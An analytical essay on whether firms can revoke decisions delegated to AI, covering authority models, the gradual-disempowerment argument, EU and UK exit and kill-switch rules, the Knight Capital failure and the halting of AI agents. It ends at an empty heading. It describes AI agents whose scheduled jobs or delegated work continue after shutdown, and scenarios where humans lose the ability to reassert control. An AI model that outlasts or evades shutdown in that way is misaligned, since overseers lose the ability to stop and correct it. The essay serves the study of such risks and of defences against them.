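# Formal and effective revocability: whether firms can take back decisions delegated to AI

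## Four layers of taking a decision back

Revocability is the capacity to withdraw a power after handing it to someone else. For a firm that uses artificial intelligence, this is usually the power to make routine business decisions, such as what to charge, whom to lend to or how much stock to order. The firm has delegated those decisions when an AI system makes them, or when staff accept nearly everything the system proposes. Formal revocability is a recognised right to end the delegation, which the firm usually keeps. Effective revocability is harder to achieve because it requires the firm to be able to end the delegation and still operate at an acceptable level.

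A hypothetical but ordinary wholesaler of car parts has 40,000 items in its catalogue. Three years ago it bought an AI system that resets every price every night. The firm can cancel the contract with thirty days' notice, and an administrator can turn the system off in under a minute. But the six people who used to set prices have left, nobody who remains knows how they did it, and finding and training replacements would take most of a year. The customers are garages that compare prices online every morning, and after a few months of bad prices most of them would be buying elsewhere.

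The wholesaler needs four things to take its pricing back from the AI system. The first is the legal right, which means that contracts, law and regulators allow it to end the delegation. The second is a technical switch-off that stops both the system and anything the system has already set going. The third is retained skill, which means having people who can still make the decisions, or simpler rules that people understand well enough to run. The fourth is economic survival, which means staying in business while decisions are slower, more expensive or worse than before. The wholesaler has the first two but not the other two.

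Other firms would fail at other layers. A manufacturer may have an undisputed right to stop its purchasing software and then find copies still placing orders from a subsidiary's servers. A haulier may be able to stop its scheduling system in seconds but have nobody left who can build a rota. An insurer might keep a full team of underwriters in daily practice and still lose its customers if it handed quotes back to them, because rivals quote in two seconds and its people need two days. The same insurer could be stuck in a five-year contract with minimum payments, so it would have the skill to take the decision back but no usable right to do so. Passing at one layer is therefore poor evidence of passing at another, and each needs its own test.

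Economic survival also depends on what other firms do. If the insurer gives up its AI while rivals keep theirs (a unilateral switch-off), it competes against firms that quote in two seconds. If all insurers give up their AI together (a joint switch-off), customers wait two days everywhere and the insurer may lose nothing.

### Formal and real authority

Economists worked on a version of this problem long before firms could delegate decisions to AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have rights over a board they barely control. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often approve whatever the divisions send up.

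Their model explains why a sensible person would let this happen. A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project out of several, or none. At the start neither knows what any project is worth, and at least one is so bad that picking blind is worse than doing nothing. The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit B. With probability E she learns what the projects are worth and picks that one. With probability e the agent learns it, and he proposes his own favourite, which earns her αB on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his interests agree with hers. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff is

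E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what it costs her to find things out. The middle term covers the cases where she knows nothing and he knows something. She then accepts his proposal, because her alternatives are inaction or a blind guess. The agent has real authority in those cases, although she could overrule him at any moment.

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.1, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. If the principal keeps the agent, she can expect about 0.75B before her own costs. If she dismisses the agent and knows no more than she did before, she can expect 0.1B. She is therefore much better off keeping the agent, even though she gives up control over most decisions.

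The principal also has less reason to learn. In the model, she investigates until the marginal cost of knowledge equals (1 − eα)B, which is 0.28B with the same numbers, compared with B if she had no agent. So a more competent and better-disposed agent leaves her with less to gain from understanding the business herself, which is the retained-skill problem. A firm is in a worse position than the principal, because she decides afresh how much to learn about each set of projects, while the wholesaler needs most of a year to rebuild a pricing team.

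Aghion and Tirole then list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the superior keeps every formal right. One is overload, since a superior with many subordinates has little attention for each. Another is urgency, since each day spent checking loses sales when a product will soon be obsolete, so the superior checks briefly or not at all. Both conditions are extreme in automated pricing. A manager who wanted to examine 40,000 new prices before the garages open could look at perhaps a few dozen.

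They also consider a case where the agent starts a project without asking and the boss can stop it later at a cost c. She intervenes only when she would gain more than c from her own choice. They call this contingent delegation, and their political example is a president whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. The boss keeps the formal right to overrule, but she leaves mistakes uncorrected when fixing them would gain her less than c, so the higher c is, the fewer decisions she overrules.

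Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, go further than Aghion and Tirole and argue that a firm cannot formally delegate a decision to a subordinate at all, because the boss can always overturn it. Delegation inside a firm then rests on an informal understanding that the boss will not do so. If they are right, nearly all firms have formal revocability over decisions delegated internally, so an observer learns almost nothing from finding that a particular firm has it. This does not extend to outside suppliers, because a contract with one can restrict the firm's right to leave.

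### When the agent is software

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that these theories largely predate modern AI and do not consider organisations in which a model is one of the decision-makers. The paper proposes a policy that keeps adjusting how much authority the AI holds as evidence about it comes in. Such a policy needs people who can resume making the decisions whenever the evidence is unfavourable.

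*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives reason to doubt that condition. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to include an AI that finds the principal's best option with a fixed probability and without effort, and a human employee who must work to learn anything. Suppose the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and its choice is worth half as much to the employee as his own favourite. His marginal reward for learning is 60% of the value of that favourite if he holds the right to decide, and 20% if the AI does. When the AI holds the right, he is therefore more tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel", as the paper puts it, and he makes even less effort as the AI improves.

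The loss can outweigh the gain from the AI. In one worked case, effort becomes steadily harder for the employee, and his choices give the principal 80% of the value of her best option. Putting an AI in charge then leaves her worse off than having no AI unless it finds the right answer at least three times in four. The AI in this model has no aims of its own and picks the principal's preferred option whenever it finds it, so the damage comes entirely from people who stop learning. This is only a model, and how much skill real staff lose is an empirical question.

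Commercial systems involve a vendor, which the 1997 model lacks. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes three levels of control. The vendor fixes the model's general dispositions in training, the firm writes instructions and designs the workflow, and the user asks the questions. The firm can shift the model's recommendations only within limits the vendor has set, and Park gives a way to calculate how tight those limits are. If a system favours one of two options 90% of the time under neutral wording, bringing it to even odds takes a shift of 0.51 nats, a unit for the distance between two probability distributions. At 99.9% it takes 2.76 nats, more than five times as much. In Park's experiments, a version of Meta's Llama model with the vendor's alignment training was much less able to change its recommendation than one without it, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason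 to do so.

Managers who dislike a subordinate's judgement can usually redirect him before considering dismissal. A firm using vendor software may not be able to redirect it, in which case the firm has to rely more on revocation. Park's findings concern high-stakes management decisions on hosted models. A firm that runs a model itself and controls its training is in a different position.

### Measuring a reversal

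Two useful measures are halt time and reversion time. Halt time runs from the order to stop until the system starts no further actions. Reversion time runs from the decision to revoke until the firm reaches a stated minimum level of service without the AI. The minimum has to be stated because reversion time depends on it. After a year of hiring, our wholesaler might be able to review every price once a month, but it might never again be able to do so overnight.

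Unassisted performance, the measure for retained skill, is how well staff who normally use the AI do the same work without it. For economic survival there are two measures. Market-share loss is the fall in a firm's share of sales after switch-off compared with the share it would have held otherwise, a figure that someone has to estimate because nobody can observe it. Reversion cost is

K + Σ (normal margin − actual margin)

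where K is one-off spending on the change and the sum runs over each week (or month) until performance settles.

A luckier wholesaler might have loyal customers and a normal margin of €500,000 a week. It spends €1.5 million on recruitment, training and a simple pricing tool. It earns €200,000 a week for twenty weeks and €400,000 a week for the next twenty, then settles at €450,000. The lost margin is €6 million in the first period and €2 million in the second, which brings the reversion cost to €9.5 million. This figure excludes the remaining shortfall of €50,000 a week, about €2.6 million a year, because the formula only counts losses until performance settles. Also, a cost that a firm could recover over a decade can bankrupt it in month five if its credit runs out, so the figure means little until it is compared with the firm's reserves.

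All of this concerns reversion, which means returning decisions to people or to simpler rules without a comparable AI system. Substitution means replacing one AI system or supplier with another while the decisions stay delegated. The wholesaler could probably move to a rival vendor in a few weeks. This would show that it does not depend on its first vendor, which is useful to know in a price negotiation or a bankruptcy, but it would still have nobody who can set a price.

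A pause is weak evidence of how a permanent exit would go. If a firm's pricing system fails for a day, staff can reuse the previous day's prices and work overtime to fix the worst errors by hand. Because everyone expects the system back, the firm does not hire, customers do not leave, and the contract and data stay in place. In a permanent exit, the old prices go stale and staff cannot keep working overtime. A short pause can instead make exit look harder than it would be, because it captures the confusion of the first days and ends before people have had time to adapt.

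### The gradual disempowerment argument

Whether firms can revert also matters to an argument about society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, these three systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI takes over that work, the systems stop needing people, and votes and purchases influence them less. Trouble in one area then spreads to others, for instance when firms use profits from automation to lobby for more automation. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and cannot recover the ability to do so.

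Two steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument are claims about revocability, though they do not use the word. They expect competition to penalise firms that keep strict human oversight, possibly until those firms are no longer competitive. This amounts to predicting that a firm would not survive economically if it alone switched off its AI. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, even before it does. Retained skill would then decline early, while the legal right and the off switch still appeared sound.

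*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about national security, gives a shorter and blunter version. Under the heading "Erosion of Control", it describes firms that must rely on AI decisions because their competitors do, and then a pace of business that only more AI can match. Eventually "people lose the skills needed to reassert command", and switching the AI off would hurt people's livelihoods. Each step in this account saves time or money, and no one intends to give up authority.

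Both accounts reason from incentives, and neither measures what happens to a firm that gives up its AI. If firms can bear the losses from reverting, a society that dislikes where delegation is leading can still turn back, firm by firm or by regulation. If they cannot, the formal rights may all survive but be of little use. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. But even if every firm in an industry could revert, none might want to go first, and the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear would continue.

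Kulveit and colleagues propose economic indicators that include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. These would measure how much people have delegated, but not whether anyone could reverse it. Two wholesalers whose AI systems each set 95% of prices would score the same on the decision indicator, even if one had its staff price the whole catalogue by hand for a week every quarter and the other had no staff to do so. Kulveit and colleagues come closer to addressing reversibility when they ask at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised, but they propose no indicator for this. Methods for scoring reversibility in advance have come from elsewhere.

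### The electricity objection

A sceptic can object that firms depend on electricity in the same way. A firm has the legal right to cancel its supply and can throw the main switch in a second, but almost any firm that did so would be ruined within weeks. Firms therefore fail on economic survival as badly with electricity as the wholesaler does with AI, yet nobody says that they have lost control to the electricity grid. Hendrycks and colleagues invite this objection by comparing AI infrastructure to power grids that a society cannot shut off without immense cost. If that cost does not amount to a loss of control with the grid, it is unclear why it should with AI.

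The usual distinction is that electricity does not choose among a firm's options. The current is the same whether a wholesaler charges €40 or €60 for a brake disc. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the grid has neither formal nor real authority, and a firm that depends on it completely still makes every decision itself. A pricing system, however, chooses the price. Park argues that even software that only advises can acquire real authority if it proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off.

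The objection fails as a general dismissal because the two kinds of dependence are fundamentally different. Some AI systems are much like electricity in this respect, though. When software applies a rule the firm wrote, such as cost plus 20%, whoever wrote the rule still makes the choice, and the firm depends on the software mostly for fast arithmetic. Handing over real authority also does not necessarily do harm. The principal in the numerical example gave up most of her control and gained by it, and with α near 1 she would have little to regret.

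Managers are a better comparison for the sceptic than electricity, because firms have always depended on them and they make choices, as AI does. A company that lost all its managers overnight would collapse as surely as one that lost its power. But the two kinds of dependence can still differ in whether people keep the skills needed to take the work back. A firm that loses its managers can hire others, because many people elsewhere do similar work and stay in practice. If most wholesalers hand their pricing to software, after some years there may be few experienced price-setters left to hire.

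## The legal right to leave: European exit rules for banks and cloud customers

The car-parts wholesaler could cancel its pricing system with thirty days' notice only because its contract allowed it. Many suppliers offer worse terms, and a customer with little bargaining power has to accept them. European legislators have therefore written some exit rights into law. The rules go furthest for banks, insurers and other financial firms, because the failure of one technology supplier could interrupt payments or lending at many of them at once.

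### DORA and the tested exit plan

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial firms buy information and communication technology (ICT) services. It defines these broadly, as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. The definition does not single out AI models, but it very likely covers a hosted model that a bank sends loan applications to and gets decisions back from.

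Article 28, in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires financial firms to make sure they can terminate an ICT contract in four situations:

- The supplier has significantly breached the law or the contract.
- Monitoring has turned up circumstances that could alter how the service performs, such as a material change in the supplier's situation.
- The supplier has shown weaknesses in managing its own ICT risks, particularly in protecting data.
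- The arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively.

All four grounds involve something going wrong with the supplier or the arrangement. None clearly helps a bank that concludes it has handed too many lending decisions to a model, even though the model works as promised. That bank would need an ordinary right to cancel. DORA requires every ICT contract to state termination rights and minimum notice periods, but it does not fix how long the notice should be.

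The duty to plan an exit is narrower than the duty to have termination rights, because it applies only to services that support a "critical or important function". DORA defines this as a function whose disruption would materially impair the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with its licence and financial law. A retail bank would normally need an exit plan for an AI tool that supports consumer lending, but not for one that drafts the staff newsletter. The firm decides for itself whether a function qualifies before it signs the contract, records the decision in a register of all its ICT contracts and gives the register to its supervisor on request.

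For critical or important functions, the firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, falling short of regulatory requirements or harming the service its clients receive. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period, because most exit plans would fail if a supplier could cut off a bank overnight.

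DORA also requires exit plans to be "sufficiently tested", but does not specify what testing is sufficient. It applies a general rule of proportionality, so a small insurer with simple products can do less than a large bank. A supplementary regulation, 2024/1773, requires plans to be realistic and feasible, to be based on plausible scenarios, and to have a timetable compatible with the contract's termination terms. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a form from a software vendor, interprets this regulation as requiring a separate plan for each contract that supports a critical or important function. The template includes a log of every test and instructions for carrying out the exit.

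None of these provisions expressly requires a firm to operate for even a day without the supplier. For example, a bank that lets a hosted model decide 3,000 consumer loan applications a day could test its exit plan by sending last month's applications to a second supplier's model and comparing the answers. Or its managers could spend an afternoon discussing what they would do. Neither test involves a loan officer deciding an application. The first provides much better evidence than the second, but the supervisor would judge whether either is sufficient.

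### Stressed exit in the United Kingdom

In its statement *SS2/21*, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) says it expects banks and insurers that outsource work to plan for a "stressed exit". A firm would use this only for disruption it cannot manage in any other way, for example when a supplier becomes insolvent. The firm may bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or use another viable method. The PRA has no preference among these and focuses on whether important services continue.

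Under the PRA's approach, firms must judge success by measurable criteria such as cost, functionality and time, and by their "impact tolerance", the most disruption to an important service they could accept. This standard is more useful for AI than DORA's. Read literally, DORA's requirement to exit without disruption rules out almost any return of 3,000 daily decisions to people, so it pushes a bank towards a second model. The PRA's standard would let the bank state that it can tolerate answering applicants within five days for up to three months, and then work out whether staff could manage that. Such a plan would include an estimate of reversion time.

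The PRA also wants firms to start planning before they sign. At that stage, a firm should estimate what an exit would cost, how long it would take and what resources it would need, and use its evaluation of a stressed exit to identify the necessary assets and skills. The testing standard is less strict. Firms should take reasonable steps to test their plans "as far as possible", which again could allow paper exercises.

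In 2019 the PRA reviewed how insurers prepared for the failure of outside companies that administered their policies. It praised some plans for naming the people responsible and having senior managers' approval, and others for considering whether the insurer would need more staff to take the work back and where those staff would sit. It also praised contracts that provided for the supplier's employees to transfer to the insurer under British employment law.

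Taking over a failed supplier's staff works well when the supplier employs two hundred clerks who already know how to administer the insurer's policies. If the supplier does the work with an AI system and a dozen engineers, there are almost no experienced clerks to take over. An insurer that kept its old contingency plan after its supplier automated could have a valid clause for transferring staff but still lack the people to administer its policies.

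Another practice from the review was for insurers that shared a supplier to plan together for its failure. The failure of an AI supplier would resemble a joint switch-off, with every insurer that relied on it trying to hire the same few people at the same time.

### Switching cloud suppliers

The EU's Data Act reaches far more firms than DORA because it covers cloud customers in every industry. According to Kennedys' *From hitch to switch*, the Act's switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A customer can begin to leave at any time, and the supplier cannot demand more than two months' notice. CMS's *Data Act and Cloud Service Providers (Part 2)* explains that the customer can then move its data to another supplier, move it to its own infrastructure or have the supplier erase it.

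Once the notice period ends, a transition period of up to 30 days begins. The text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* requires the supplier to give reasonable help and keep the service running during that time. Deloitte Legal notes that the transition can last up to seven months in exceptional cases. The longest wait from notice to the end of the service is therefore normally about three months, or about nine in exceptional cases. After the transition, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

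Suppliers will generally lose the right to charge for switching or extracting data on 12 January 2027, though Kennedys mentions limited cost-based exceptions. They can still impose proportionate penalties for ending a contract early, according to Deloitte Legal. For example, an insurer with three years left on a contract that costs €50,000 a month owes €1.8 million over the remaining term. If a penalty of one third counted as proportionate, the insurer would pay €600,000 to leave, even though moving its data cost nothing. The Act lets the European Commission set up a system to monitor switching charges, but the provision, as reproduced by DATUREX, does not mention early termination penalties.

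These rules apply to an AI model supplied as a service only if it counts as a "data processing service" under the Act, meaning on-demand access over a network to shared computing resources. DLA Piper (2025) concludes that most suppliers of software, platforms or infrastructure over the internet must comply, but mentions exceptions for services largely custom-built for one customer and for short-term test versions. The rules probably cover a standard model that thousands of firms reach through the same interface, since it resembles ordinary online software. A model that a vendor built around one insurer's claims process might fall under the first exception. The law firm Garrigues assumes that the switching rules can apply to AI, since it discusses how they interact with the EU's AI Act when a customer moves a high-risk system in the cloud.

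Garrigues is concerned about deletion, because the Data Act requires the supplier to erase the customer's data at the end of the switching process, while the AI Act requires firms that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Such a firm therefore has to copy its logs before it leaves. It would want them anyway, because a record of the system's decisions is one of the few things new staff could use to learn the work.

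The wholesaler would get back its catalogue, its sales records and probably three years of nightly prices, but not the model that chose those prices. Hannes Snellman also reproduces the clause that lets suppliers withhold data about the internal functioning of their service where trade secrets are at risk, provided that this does not impede or delay the switch. A vendor would almost certainly put the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in that category. A new pricing team could find some patterns in the old prices, for instance that brake discs went up before winter, but it would have to guess at the reasons.

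These rules may change. On 19 November 2025, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) shows the package's amendments marked up in the Act. The Commission proposed, among other changes, exempting some smaller suppliers from parts of the switching rules. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the data part of the package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February, with negotiations between the institutions to follow. The existing rules and the January 2027 date stand until the institutions adopt a final text.

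### The power to override a single decision

The AI part of the Omnibus moved faster. Legislators adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The adopted text postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14.

Unlike the other rules, Article 14 covers control over a system in use, whoever supplies it. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can decide not to use them in a particular case, and can disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to bring a system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure, much as trading rules require a kill switch. A separate article requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

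The high-risk category includes AI that screens job applicants, assesses the creditworthiness of individuals or prices life and health insurance. It also includes some AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The bank's consumer lending model would normally fall into this category, but the wholesaler's pricing system would not. The duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

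At the bank, Article 14 would let an overseer reject any of the day's 3,000 decisions. It would also let her stop the model, but then nobody would be available to decide the 3,000 new applications that arrive each day. The Act requires her to be competent to oversee the system, but that competence does not give the bank a workforce able to replace it. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, she has the right to overrule every decision but time to examine very few. Article 14 addresses part of this problem by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

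### When the supplier ends the contract

Suppliers have exit rights too, and OpenAI tried to use its right in 2026. Cursor is a program for writing software with AI, and its users can choose among models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it meant to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date.

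In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it was withdrawing its models because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Other companies belonging to Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had broken their agreements with OpenAI, it said. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days, and that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, but had no evident right to a later one.

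The European rules would have given Cursor little help. The Data Act's switching rules limit how much notice a customer has to give but set no minimum notice for a supplier that wants to end the contract. A bank that used a model for a critical function would be better protected, because DORA requires its contract to include a transition period. Software companies that relied on Cursor were even further from these protections, because they were not parties to Cursor's contract with OpenAI.

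The practical damage might have been small. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* reported that Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's models at about 5% of user traffic. The figure is second-hand and comes from a company with an interest in appearing independent, but if it is roughly right, most users would barely have noticed the withdrawal.

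In the end OpenAI did not cut off access. On 12 November it extended the arrangement without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. By the end of that month SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models available and added its most advanced one, Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement included stronger protections on how customers may use the models, and that its financial terms were not disclosed. OpenAI has not explained the reversal. Clubic reports unconfirmed speculation that it wanted the revenue before its stock market listing.

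The shutoff never happened, so it is unclear how well Cursor's customers would have coped. But the dispute shows that a takeover in which customers have no say can change their supplier's legal position. For 96 days, a firm whose developers used OpenAI's models through Cursor could not know whether it would keep them. A government can cause the same uncertainty, as the Pentagon did when it ordered the removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

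### Measuring the legal layer

Much of the legal right to leave is easy to measure because it is written down. An auditor can record who may end a contract and on what grounds. The auditor should record the customer's and supplier's notice periods separately, since the Cursor contract shows that the supplier's can matter more. Exit charges should include early termination penalties as well as fees for moving data. The auditor can also list what data the customer gets back, in what format and by when.

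The date of the last exit test is just as easy to record, but it means little without a note of what the firm did, since a discussion among managers last month is weaker evidence than a live transfer two years ago. DORA's registers already collect some of this information for financial firms. The standard template includes fields for whether an exit plan exists and how difficult it would be to bring the service back in-house, but the firm fills these in itself and has an incentive to be optimistic.

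The larger gap is that a firm can meet all the rules without asking whether anyone on its staff could do the work. DORA and the PRA both accept a move to another supplier as a complete exit, and the Data Act exists largely to make such moves easier. This addresses the legislators' concern, which was dependence on a particular company. It also gives firms a reason to plan for a change of supplier, which is usually cheaper than keeping people in reserve.

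Bringing a service in-house may not return decisions to people either. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) argues that when firms use AI coding agents to build software they would previously have bought, they own the code but still depend on outside AI infrastructure. His analysis is conceptual and does not measure how common this dependence is. If the bank cancelled its lending service and had an AI agent build a replacement, it could truthfully record in its exit plan that it had brought the function in-house, even though a model still decided every loan.

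Suppose the bank is legally entitled to leave its supplier with two months' notice, pay no penalty and get all its data back. Last quarter it successfully moved a week of applications to a second supplier's model. It employs 30 loan officers, who handle unusual cases. If an application takes 40 minutes to assess by hand, 3,000 applications a day would take 2,000 hours, so the bank would need about 286 officers working seven hours a day. Its 30 officers could decide 315 applications a day, or roughly one in ten.

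## Stopping the system: Knight Capital and the kill switch

The bank's exit plan assumes that the lending model will stop when someone switches it off. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, took roughly 45 minutes to stop its software. It lost more than $460 million on the software's trades in that time. The software followed fixed rules for splitting up customers' orders and sending them to exchanges. It was not AI, but it acted far faster than staff could follow, as an AI system can.

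Knight wrote the software, ran it on its own servers, and could turn it off without anyone's permission, so the firm had full formal revocability throughout.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function of its order router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The router, SMARS, took in a customer's order and sent out smaller ones until it had bought or sold the full amount. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked when a Power Peg order was complete, and did not retest the function. After that, Power Peg would keep trading indefinitely if activated. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

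In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one failed to copy it to the last of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

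From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading after filling each customer's order. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

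Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

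Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg, and further customer orders now activated it there. Rolling back is a common response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault.

Knight's halt time is unknown because the SEC does not record when anyone gave the order to stop. The 45 minutes also include the time staff spent noticing the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they had some reason to hesitate, since SMARS carried about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would have interrupted legitimate orders. Yet one of Knight's trading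 groups had already automated this kind of decision, with strategies that shut down by themselves when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

SMARS made an average of about 89,000 unwanted trades a minute. At that pace, if Knight had disconnected it after five minutes, the firm would have faced roughly 440,000 trades and $740 million in positions, instead of 4 million trades and $6.65 billion.

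### What a trading kill switch cancels

Knight was already breaking a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule requires automatic controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take a firm past a preset credit or capital limit, so it works mainly by stopping orders before they reach the market. In Knight's case, the SEC also treated guidance on when to disconnect as part of the rule's general duty to manage risk.

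Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. Their initial review mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The EU's rule on stopping is more explicit. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the rule as applicable since January 2018, and the UK has kept the same wording in *Resilience of Trading Systems*. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator,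 was asked whether firms needed a single button to cancel everything. It replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm must be able to pull any or all outstanding orders at once.

Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders. If a firm has an order in the market for 1,000 shares and has bought 300, the kill function cancels the other 700 and the firm still owns the 300. Cancelling orders also does not stop the algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm has to block or disconnect it too. At Knight, a kill function could not have reversed trades that had already gone through. Knight's loss on those trades was about 7% of the value of its positions.

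Exchanges need their own kill function because a firm whose systems are failing may be unable to operate its switch. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The same article provides separately for revoking completed trades when the venue's own systems malfunction, a condition that a fault in a member's router would not meet.

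### Agents that pay, order and edit records

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps, often by acting in other systems. A firm might let one pay invoices, order stock or change customer records. To stop it properly, the firm has to prevent new actions, cancel those in progress and correct those that are complete. Cancelling is probably harder than in share trading, where venues have standard ways to withdraw an order. An agent may have sent instructions to a bank, forty suppliers and a customer database, each with its own rules on what can be reversed.

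An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so someone has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse the changes it has made to records. Suppose an agent wrongly raises 5,000 customers' credit limits overnight and the firm halts it in the morning. The firm can restore the old limits if it logged them, but it cannot undo the sales it has already made on credit.

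The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. It urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor their activity and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice.

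The NCSC also warned that ending an agent's processes may not be enough, Gulf News reports. Emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. For example, an agent could have scheduled a job on another server or passed part of its work to a second agent, and both would continue after the original process ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported that earlier NCSC guidance told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong.

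A firm can also set an agent to stop unless someone decides it should continue. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents credentials that expire after a set time. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. A deadline avoids the open-ended diagnosis at Knight, but it has to suit the speed of the system. SMARS, at its average rate, would have made about 2.7 million trades in 30 minutes.

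### Restarting after an outage

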